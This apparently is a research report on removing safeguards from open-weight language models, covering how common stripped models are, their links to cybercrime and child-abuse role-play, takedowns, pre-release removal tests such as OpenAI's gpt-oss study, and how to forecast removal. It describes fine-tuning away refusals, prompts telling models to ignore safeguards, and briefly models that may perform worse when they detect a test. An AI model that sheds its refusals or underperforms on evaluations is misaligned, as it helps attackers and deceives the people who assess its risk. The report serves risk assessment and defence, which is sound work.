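*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly accessible computers running Ollama, software for hosting AI models. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. These are only prompts, so they don't count as removal. The share among all users could be quite different, because the scan could read only the instructions that a computer exposed, and most people who run a model at home don't open it to the internet.

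### Cybercrime, extremism and child abuse

A crime that involves AI is evidence about safeguard removal only if the criminal used a model whose safeguards had been removed. Often the model is unknown or still had its safeguards. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence and to make deepfake child sexual abuse material.

The most direct evidence concerns cybercrime. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums for the names of the models they had identified. They found 32 relevant listings, of which 20 advertised applications and 12 had experienced users teaching newcomers how to build their own. The listings confirm that criminals discuss and sell such models, but the count is small, and the search would miss sellers who hide the model's name.

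The best-known product in those listings, WormGPT, is a poor example of safeguard removal. Its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an early open model that was never trained to refuse requests. Criminals were therefore selling unrestricted AI before there were many safeguards to remove. Later versions may differ, and 10a Labs found at least one imitation of WormGPT that relies on a stripped model or on the service of a company that offers one. It also found a developer who maintains a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on the same stripped model. However, 10a Labs traced no attack to these tools.

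The evidence of extremist use is weaker still. WXXI News describes only one specific case, in which a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors such groups, brought the claim to light. "Uncensored" could mean a model stripped of its safeguards, a model that never had any, or a website with loose rules. The person may also have been boasting.

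The clearest case involving child abuse is a text-based erotic role-play service described by Lin and colleagues. It had over 14,000 active users, some of whom had written scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The researchers learned from users' discussions that the service ran on two publicly available models without safeguards, offered under new names. This is a confirmed deployment by a business with paying customers, but the link between the missing safeguards and the abusive material is incomplete, because customers on the more expensive plans could also choose ordinary models such as GPT-4.

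Synthetic images of child abuse are a separate problem that the repository studies can't measure. Lin and colleagues collected only models that generate text, and Sokhansanj excluded image generators, while noting that people routinely use them to make deepfakes and pornography. Image generators tend to be much smaller than language models, so altering one at home is more common and harder to track. The counts of stripped language models should not be used to estimate how many altered image generators exist, or the reverse.

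### Companies that deploy stripped models

Some deployers use the removal of safeguards as a selling point. Lin and colleagues examined 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored AI and confirmed, partly by watching network traffic, that 52 used openly available models without safeguards. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered several services. About 70% charged money. Nearly half used at least one model commercially in breach of its license.

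Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 10a Labs, it also commissioned a new model with its safeguards removed, based on Mistral's Small 24B, from the creator of a well-known family of such models. Venice says the model refuses 2.2% of requests. Redistributors made 73 copies of it, about 30 times the average for a model with its safeguards removed. On GitHub, 77 projects use either the model or Venice's service.

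Venice's commission matters for forecasts because it adds a commercial motive that a survey of hobbyists would miss. The company paid to have the safeguards removed from a Mistral model, and because the modified weights became public, everyone else got that model for free. Venice did not need Mistral's cooperation because the original model's weights were open.

A customer who wants fewer safeguards on a hosted model has to ask the provider, which can refuse. These requests are usually handled in private contracts, so counts from public repositories, like those above, don't measure how common they are. A developer could publish how many requests it receives and how many it grants, which would give forecasters a figure they currently lack for hosted models.

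Mainstream hosting services offered few models with their safeguards removed in 2025. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many providers' models, and found one uncensored model among 529. Large hosting companies have reputations to protect and can see what they are serving, so most use of these models probably happens on private machines or small specialist sites.

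### What the public record leaves out

The three studies do not cover anyone who removes a model's safeguards and never uploads the result. People planning a serious crime have good reason to keep their models private, so the public record probably misses the users who matter most and overrepresents hobbyists who share their work.

Lin and colleagues also call their total a lower bound because uploaders may conceal or misdescribe what a model is, and because sites other than Hugging Face may host more such models. The total is a reasonable lower bound for all models without safeguards, but not for models whose safeguards were removed, because it includes models that never had any. 10a Labs' count could also be too high or too low, since GPT-5 may have wrongly accepted some models and the search may have missed others.

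The record also contains no measure of harm. To show that removing safeguards caused an injury or a theft, an investigator would have to identify the model the offender used, recover its output and establish that the output made a difference, since an ordinary model or a search engine might have been just as useful. None of the studies attempts this. The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that models without safeguards are safe, because police rarely have a reason to check which version of a model is on a suspect's computer.

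Despite these gaps, the record leaves little doubt that someone will remove the safeguards from a popular model of moderate size and share the result, but it gives almost no basis for estimating the damage.

### What takedowns have achieved

Hugging Face reviews models with their safeguards removed mainly when users complain, according to Lin and colleagues. They found an adult-content label on 1,916 of the 11,598 models they examined, and they take the label as a sign that the site had identified a breach of its policy. The label warns visitors but leaves the model available.

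The largest removal on record involves the second biggest redistributor in 10a Labs' data, an account that had published 936 copies, or 11% of the total. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data, and it is unclear whether the site or the owner removed them. 10a Labs states that copies of the models remain elsewhere, but it published no recount.

The claim is plausible because redistributors work from models on other people's accounts, and deleting the copies does not affect the originals. But some models may have lost their only compressed version, in which case anyone with a modest laptop would have to compress the original or wait for someone else to do it. A recount of those 936 models would show how many people were inconvenienced and for how long.

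10a Labs concludes that supply is most concentrated among redistributors. Acting against three redistributor accounts would affect half of the copies, whereas acting against three typical uploaders of originals would affect almost none. This argument holds for existing copies, but whether the effect would last depends on how quickly others step in. Compression is routine, and Hugging Face itself offers a standalone service for it. The largest redistributors also handle ordinary models, so closing their accounts would inconvenience people who have no interest in stripped ones.

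Hosting on other sites complicates any takedown. Of the models that Lin and colleagues traced beyond Hugging Face, most were on OpenCSG (2,473) and ModelScope (1,670). The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face and the five other sites. OpenCSG and WiseModel, which hosted one of the models, promised to improve their services. The researchers do not report what either site did afterward.

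Removing individual pieces of content has also had limited success. The role-play service banned scenarios about child sexual abuse and began deleting them, but some users responded by writing scenarios in which an adult character pretended to be a child.

The removal program remains available. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security work, The Irish Times reported. The program's developer is preparing for stricter rules. He told NPR that he is working to keep the program accessible even if sites such as Hugging Face take down models with their safeguards removed, according to WXXI News' version of the story.

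## Tests that remove the safeguards before release

A removal test can help a developer decide whether to publish a new model, since copies with the safeguards removed can be counted only after release. The tester tries to remove the safeguards within a stated budget to see how far a future modifier with the same budget could get. The result doesn't predict how many people will try to remove them.

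### How a removal test works

The tester first has to decide which kind of attacker to imitate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes four kinds: ordinary users who don't change the weights, skilled developers working on a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and a few actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Because copies stripped of their safeguards spread, the tester should imitate the most capable attacker who might share one.

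The tester then alters the model. Removing its refusals reveals what it already knows, while training it further in a dangerous subject can also give it new skills. A test that only removes refusals will miss what an attacker could do with further training.

Finally, the tester gives the same tasks to the original model, the altered model and some rival models. The tester can use the scores to calculate the safety gap and estimate the marginal risk. Many developers also set a fixed threshold, a level of ability at which they consider a model too dangerous to release regardless of what other models are available.

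Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests, which leave the safeguards in place, give only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. Strictly, simulated tampering also gives a lower bound, because it shows that an attacker with the tested budget can get at least that behavior out of the model, and a better attacker might get worse.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

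Researchers had known since 2023 that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals, so before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it wanted to know what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

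The researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, played the part of this attacker using the company's best training methods. They studied dangers in biology and hacking but left out a third that OpenAI tracks, AI systems that improve themselves, because the model's ability there was far below a worrying level.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. The altered model refused almost none of them and kept its general ability. The researchers then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in hacking.

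One biology test asked for long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, but the altered version beat the human expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the missing refusals and partly to greater skill. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

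The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High as well. The researchers also tested three competing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

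| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

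Removing the refusals did not change the results of the hacking tests, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands.

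Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public software for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI also reported that another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's scores on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

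In the study, OpenAI's statement about rivals refers only to gpt-oss as released and without a browser, the version most like the rivals. The altered version was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison. On the troubleshooting test, even the released version clearly beat the others.

However, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way, because they lacked the capacity to retrain every model. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of the rivals. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the case that its marginal risk was small. Without this retraining, nobody learned the worst case for the rivals, whose weights were already public.

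### How far a developer can judge its own worst case

A developer is well placed to attack its own model. OpenAI used training methods that few outsiders could match, and assembling some of its data took more expertise than a novice would have. For hacking, the team tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points, and an amateur would probably have done worse.

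The researchers still list reasons why they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, even though other work has shown that more elaborate software around a model can improve its performance. They also did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

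OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted to publish the model and chose the attack, most of the tests, the standard of comparison and the threshold. On three of its four internal tests, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser by 3 to 5 points. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High still holds, but by a slightly smaller margin.

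Outsiders can't inspect the altered models, because OpenAI kept them private, but those with enough money can repeat the exercise on the public weights. Before a release, outsiders need the developer's cooperation to do this, which is why Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models should have full access to the weights.

Wallace and colleagues also worry that a series of releases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large risk. A developer whose model fails the fixed threshold should therefore not be much reassured that competitors' models fail it too.

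### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned the removal test into a routine measurement that any developer can run. They wanted to know how often a model gives correct, usable answers to dangerous questions. A direct test would need a list of such questions with expert answers, and publishing one would itself be risky. They therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately and multiplied them:

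effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. The safety gap is the model's score with its safeguards removed minus its original score.

Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous questions and has an accuracy of 60%. Its score is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. After someone removes its safeguards, it complies 99% of the time and its accuracy falls to 58%, so its score is 0.99 × 0.58, or about 57%. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, about 54 percentage points. It comes from the increase in compliance, and the small drop in accuracy barely reduces it.

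The multiplication assumes that a model is equally likely to be right about the questions it answers and the ones it refuses. This assumption matters for the original model. If that model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions but responds to only 5, it could give useful help on anywhere from 0% to 5% of them, depending on how many of those 5 it knows. The formula gives 3%. The stripped model knows 58 answers and responds to 99 questions, so it must give useful help on either 57 or 58, and the assumption barely affects its figure.

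Dombrowski and colleagues applied their formula to five sizes of Meta's Llama-3 and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The table shows what the formula gives for their published biology results with the one removal method they used on all ten models. Sizes are in billions of weights, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | With safeguards | Stripped | Safety gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
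| Llama, 1 billion | 1% | 33% | 32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2% | 47% | 45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0% | 53% | 53 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 15% | 64% | 49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 3% | 68% | 65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 38% | 23% | −15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 50% | 53% | 3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32% | 74% | 41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 16% | 78% | 62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 18% | 77% | 60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale, because larger models know more and removing the safeguards makes that knowledge available. The overall trend is clear in both families, but it has exceptions. The gap is smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one, even though the larger model is more dangerous without safeguards. The larger model already complied with 18% of dangerous questions before removal, so there were fewer refusals to eliminate.

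A small gap can therefore mean that a model is harmless or that its safeguards were never much good. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen had poor safeguards, since it complied with 75% of the biology questions as released. A forecaster who wants to know the danger after removal should look at the stripped model's score. The gap shows how misleading a test with the safeguards in place would have been.

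The knowledge test offers four choices, so a model that answered every question at random would still get 25%. The ten models all date from 2024 and had fairly conventional safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that they would need to test more model families to show that the pattern holds generally.

The measurements also covered accidental loss of safeguards. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless answers raised its compliance with dangerous biology questions from 0% to as much as 86%. A developer can therefore use a removal test to learn how customers might remove safeguards by accident as well as on purpose.

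### What outside testers have measured

Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, ran a pilot in 2026 that collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each prompt was a single harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model and no second try. Two of the models were versions that other people had stripped of safeguards and posted, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

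Those compliance rates measure willingness to answer, not correctness. They are consistent with the toolkit's results, in which the more effective of two removal methods raised compliance with biology questions to between 98% and 100% in every model of at least 7 billion weights that it worked on. A forecaster can reasonably assume that a model whose safeguards have been competently removed will refuse almost nothing, so the main things left to measure are its knowledge and skill.

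In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, shortly before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that required turning known software flaws into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

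The evaluators also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI report no results for a version of K3 with its safeguards removed, although they did switch off the external safeguards of the closed American models they compared it with. For hacking, the omission may matter little, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. OpenAI found with gpt-oss that removing refusals makes no difference when the model isn't refusing anyway.

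The evaluation cannot show what K3 would do after further training in hacking. Such training added little to gpt-oss, but K3 is a different model, so the result may not be the same. The evaluation also left out biology, where safeguards made the biggest difference in OpenAI's study. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

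### Which developers publish removal tests

In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a published test in which its safeguards were removed before release. They had read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released by ten organizations between January and October 2025. They found no mention of such a test in the other nine reports, including those for Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, or in the reports for several popular image and video generators.

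A developer may have run a test without reporting it. Dombrowski and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta said it had assessed Llama for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but had published neither its methods nor its results. Forecasters can't use an unpublished test, and outsiders can't tell whether it was done carefully or at all.

The record for 2026 is less certain because the review's sample ended in October 2025. Tse and colleagues, writing later in 2026, call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and their example is still the gpt-oss study. Their guide is not a survey, so it may have missed a newer test.

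Z.AI, which helped write that guide, did not mention a removal test in its 2025 report on GLM-4.5. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model, then opened wider access through its service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe this sequence but do not say whether the evaluations included removing the safeguards.

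Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how cutting the hacking material affected the model as Moonshot built it. They don't show how much of the lost skill a determined modifier could restore, which a removal test would measure.

The practice was therefore rare up to October 2025, but it is unclear how far it has spread since. A review of the technical reports for the main releases of 2026, like the one Casper and colleagues did for the year before, could answer this.

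### Where the tests go wrong

If testers use a weak method to remove the safeguards, a model looks safer than it is. In Dombrowski and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one removal method raised compliance with biology questions to 73% and another to 98%. The corresponding danger scores were 53% and 73%, so the choice of method changed the score by about 20 percentage points.

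The same problem probably affects the most important model in the study, the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers could not get the stronger method to work well on it, so its score of 68% comes from the weaker one. If the stronger method had brought compliance to 99%, as it did for the 70-billion-parameter model, the score would have been about 84%.

A removal attempt can also fail. The smallest Qwen complied with fewer dangerous questions after the attempt than before, so its gap in the table is negative. Someone who saw only the result after the attempt might conclude that the model resists removal, when the tester had done the removal badly.

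Casper and colleagues report that no set of tests covers all known ways of altering a model, and they worry that developers could pass a narrow test with superficial safeguards. That concern applies especially to models designed to resist the removal of their safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested two such designs against fine-tuning but not against other well-known attacks.

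Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model performed worse when it detected a test, it would seem safer than it is, even if the tester had removed every refusal.

Results also go out of date. The gpt-oss study measured what OpenAI could do in mid-2025. Better training methods and software for running models may since have allowed attackers to get more from the same weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they change a model's training data, design, tools or form of release. Retesting helps before the weights are published, but afterwards it can only revise the forecast.

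One advantage of public weights is that anyone with enough money could repeat the gpt-oss test every year and record how the scores change. That would show how quickly a removal test loses its value, so a forecaster could add a suitable margin to the next test's results.

Even an up-to-date score may not predict harm. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognizes a correct answer, but an attacker needs it to produce and explain one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one removal method typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse but barely changed multiple-choice accuracy. In that case the danger score would be too high, because it doesn't measure the damage to the model's writing.

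OpenAI designed its troubleshooting test to more closely resemble laboratory work. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that couldn't be found online, then asked what had gone wrong when a step failed. This test is harder to pass by memorizing textbooks, but the model still only writes text. A novice who receives a correct answer must also obtain materials, handle them safely and notice mistakes that the model can't detect.

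Hacking tests come closer to the real activity because the model carries out the attack. But the network that Kimi K3 broke into was easier than most real targets. It had no active defenders, K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access to the network.

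## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Suppose a well-known developer plans to publish a language model with 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a home computer and trained in the usual way to refuse dangerous requests. Before the release, a forecaster wants to estimate whether someone will remove its safeguards, how soon, how long the altered copies will stay available, and how much they will add to the help people can already get. The model and some of the numbers below are invented, but each assumption is stated with its basis.

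### Define the event

The forecast "the safeguards won't last" is too vague to score. A more specific forecast is that, within 30 days of publication, someone other than the developer will post an altered version of the model on a public site. To count, that version must answer at least 95% of a fixed list of 200 harmful requests and score within five points of the original on a general test.

The list of requests is needed because an uploader's label doesn't prove that the model has stopped refusing. The general test excludes models that were ruined by the alteration, and the word "altered" excludes cases where someone only used a clever prompt. The forecaster should also name the tester who will decide the outcome, and accept that private removals will never be counted.

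A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. One release is too few to judge a forecaster, but if someone gives a 95% chance of safeguard removal for each of 20 releases, the safeguards should be removed from about 19 of them.

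### Choose a reference class

The base rate depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts. Lin and colleagues screened more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, and 10a Labs found 3,471 original models whose safeguards had been removed. Based on these counts, people appear to have removed the safeguards from fewer than 1% of models. That rate is a poor guide to a famous developer's new release, because most of the 700,000 models are obscure and many are themselves adaptations of other models.

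Popular models are a better reference class. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), researchers at the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards in all of them.

A record of 21 successes and no failures doesn't justify a forecast of 100%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 22 out of 23, or about 96%. The example uses 95%. Even that could be too high, because if 13% of such models resisted removal, 21 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

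The Waterloo result also shows only that researchers can defeat the safeguards. For the forecast to come true, a volunteer has to remove them. It is safe to assume someone will do so for a small, popular model, because more than a thousand accounts have already published at least one model with its safeguards removed. This is less certain for a model that needs a rack of expensive hardware. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point adds that removal is uncertain for the largest models and often makes them perform worse.

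### Estimate the time to the first removal

Press reports of safeguards being removed in minutes describe only the time spent on the work itself. A forecaster also has to allow for the time before anyone starts. 10a Labs found one uploader who had covered 72 model families in 79 days, almost one a day, and was competing with many others.

For the example, assume a 95% chance that the model is ordinary, in which case there is an even chance that someone strips it within two days. In the remaining 5% of cases the model somehow resists, and an even chance takes a year. Both waiting times are guesses, though the pace of that uploader makes the first one plausible. The chance of a removal by day *t* is then:

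0.95 × (1 − 0.5^(t/2)) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.5^(t/365))

This gives 87% after a week and 95% after 30 days. If the two days were really two weeks, the figures would fall to 28% and 74%. A one-week forecast therefore depends mostly on how quickly volunteers get to work, while a forecast over several months depends on whether the model belongs to the resistant 5%.

### Estimate how far it spreads

Once someone has posted a stripped model, hosting sites might take it down. On average, other people repackage each original 2.4 times, which leaves 3.4 items to remove. If each item has an 80% chance of being taken down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are removed is 0.8^3.4, or about 47%.

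Popular uploaders' work is copied more often, and one prolific uploader had roughly 9.4 copies per original. Counting the original, that makes 10.4 items to remove. If each has an independent 80% chance of being removed, the chance that all of them are is 0.8^10.4, or about 10%.

Independence is unrealistic because takedowns tend to come in groups. A site that bans stripped models would remove many at once, and the 936 copies on one large account disappeared from Hugging Face together. If all the items were either kept or removed together, the chance of losing them all would be 80%, however many there were. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance that every copy disappears, and the error grows with the number of copies. For the prolific uploader, the true chance could be anywhere between 10% and 80%.

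Other assumptions err in the opposite direction, probably by more. The 80% takedown rate is very generous. Hugging Face had labelled, but not removed, 16.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified. If 16.5% were the takedown rate, all 3.4 items would be taken down about 0.2% of the time. The calculation also ignores people who have already downloaded the model and can repost it.

Some communities back up models so that they stay available after a host deletes them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a forum where people share image models for making fake nudes. Nearly all of these models were on a single archive site, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. This shows that a model can remain available after the main hosting sites remove it. The 63% is not a survival rate, though, because an archive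 meant for deleted models will contain many of them. Image models may also spread differently from language models.

### Measure what remains and subtract what already exists

The forecaster takes the stripped model's ability from a removal test. Suppose the stripped model complies with 98% of dangerous questions and can answer 69% of them correctly. Multiplying the two gives a danger score of about 68%. If the best stripped model already available scores 62% on the same test, the new release raises the best available score by about 6 points.

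Six points is small compared with the errors in such tests, since changing the removal method moved one of Dombrowski and colleagues' scores by about 20 points. The tester therefore has to remove the safeguards from both models with the same method and give both the same further training. Otherwise, differences in how the models were tested could account for all 6 points.

| Quantity | Assumption | Basis | Result |
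|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is ordinary | 95% | 21 of 21 popular models defeated | Sets the long-run limit |
| Wait for first removal | Even chance within 2 days, or within a year if the model resists | Guesses, the first guided by one uploader's pace | 87% in a week, 95% in 30 days |
| Items to take down | 1 original and 2.4 copies | Average on Hugging Face | 3.4 items |
| Takedown rate | 80% each, independent | Generous guess | All vanish 47% of the time |
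| Stripped model's danger score | 98% × 69% | Invented test result | 68% |
| Best stripped model already available | 62% | Invented test result | Release adds 6 points |

These assumptions give about a 50% chance that someone removes the model's safeguards within 30 days and at least one public item survives the takedowns (95% × 53%). The chance rises to 86% with 9.4 copies and to 95% with a takedown rate of 16.5%. A sensible forecaster would publish a figure near the top of that range and say that the takedown rate accounts for most of the difference.

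The procedure does not predict harm, because nobody has measured how often help from a model stripped of its safeguards leads to an injury or a theft. Multiplying the 6 points by a number of downloads would therefore give a falsely precise figure.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The subtraction above holds only for the day of release. Forecasters can predict when open-weight models will reach a particular ability by using how far these models lag behind the best closed (hosted) models.

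In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. It compared them on an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch found the best open-weight model available, then looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

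The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its plausible range was 148.4 to 159.3, so under the looser rule it could count as level with some models newer than GPT-5.

Epoch warns that its own method may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testing could overstate the gap, because outside testers often use open models through hosting services that may run them badly.

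UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

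UK AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer and slightly longer estimate. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its hacking index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again, and neither applies to biology.

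The lag has also varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas the first really capable open reasoning model appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A forecast can reasonably start from the average of past lags, but it should give a range.

### What the lag means for preparation time

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, defenders with access to those models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can get the same skill without safeguards. Refusals built into the eventual open model add little to this period. In the worked example, they would typically add two days to a wait of 4 to 7 months.

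In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. If the 4-to-7-month lag held, a comparable open-weight model would appear between August and November. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it was still well behind.

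Whether the time is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a period in which selected defenders get access to an AI model before the public does. This gives them a real head start only if they put their protections in place before the public release and before attackers find another route to the same ability.

Suppose that defenders take six months on average, a rate of 2 per year. Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 per year, or an average wait of just over a year. If waiting times follow the exponential pattern he assumes, the chance that defenders finish in time is:

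μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the period in years. If the period is the open-closed lag, the chance is about 42% for a four-month lag and 56% for a seven-month lag. The three extra months would help, but many defenders would still be late. Commey's rate is illustrative and the six months is assumed, so these figures mainly show how much preparation depends on the defenders' speed.

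People in the industry disagree about that speed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

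A recent Epoch study supports the critic on one point. In it, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Preparation is therefore incomplete until the update is on users' computers.

### What each forecasting method can predict

The worked example mixes several methods, including trend extrapolation. Extrapolation works best for quantities that someone already counts, such as uploads, but the choice of curve can determine the forecast. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new models without safeguards in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. A straight line through those points gives about 1,300 for March 2026, and constant percentage growth gives about 4,200. 10a Labs, using a somewhat different definition, found a peak of 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. The straight line came closer than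 constant percentage growth, but a forecast of no growth after March 2025 would have been closer still.

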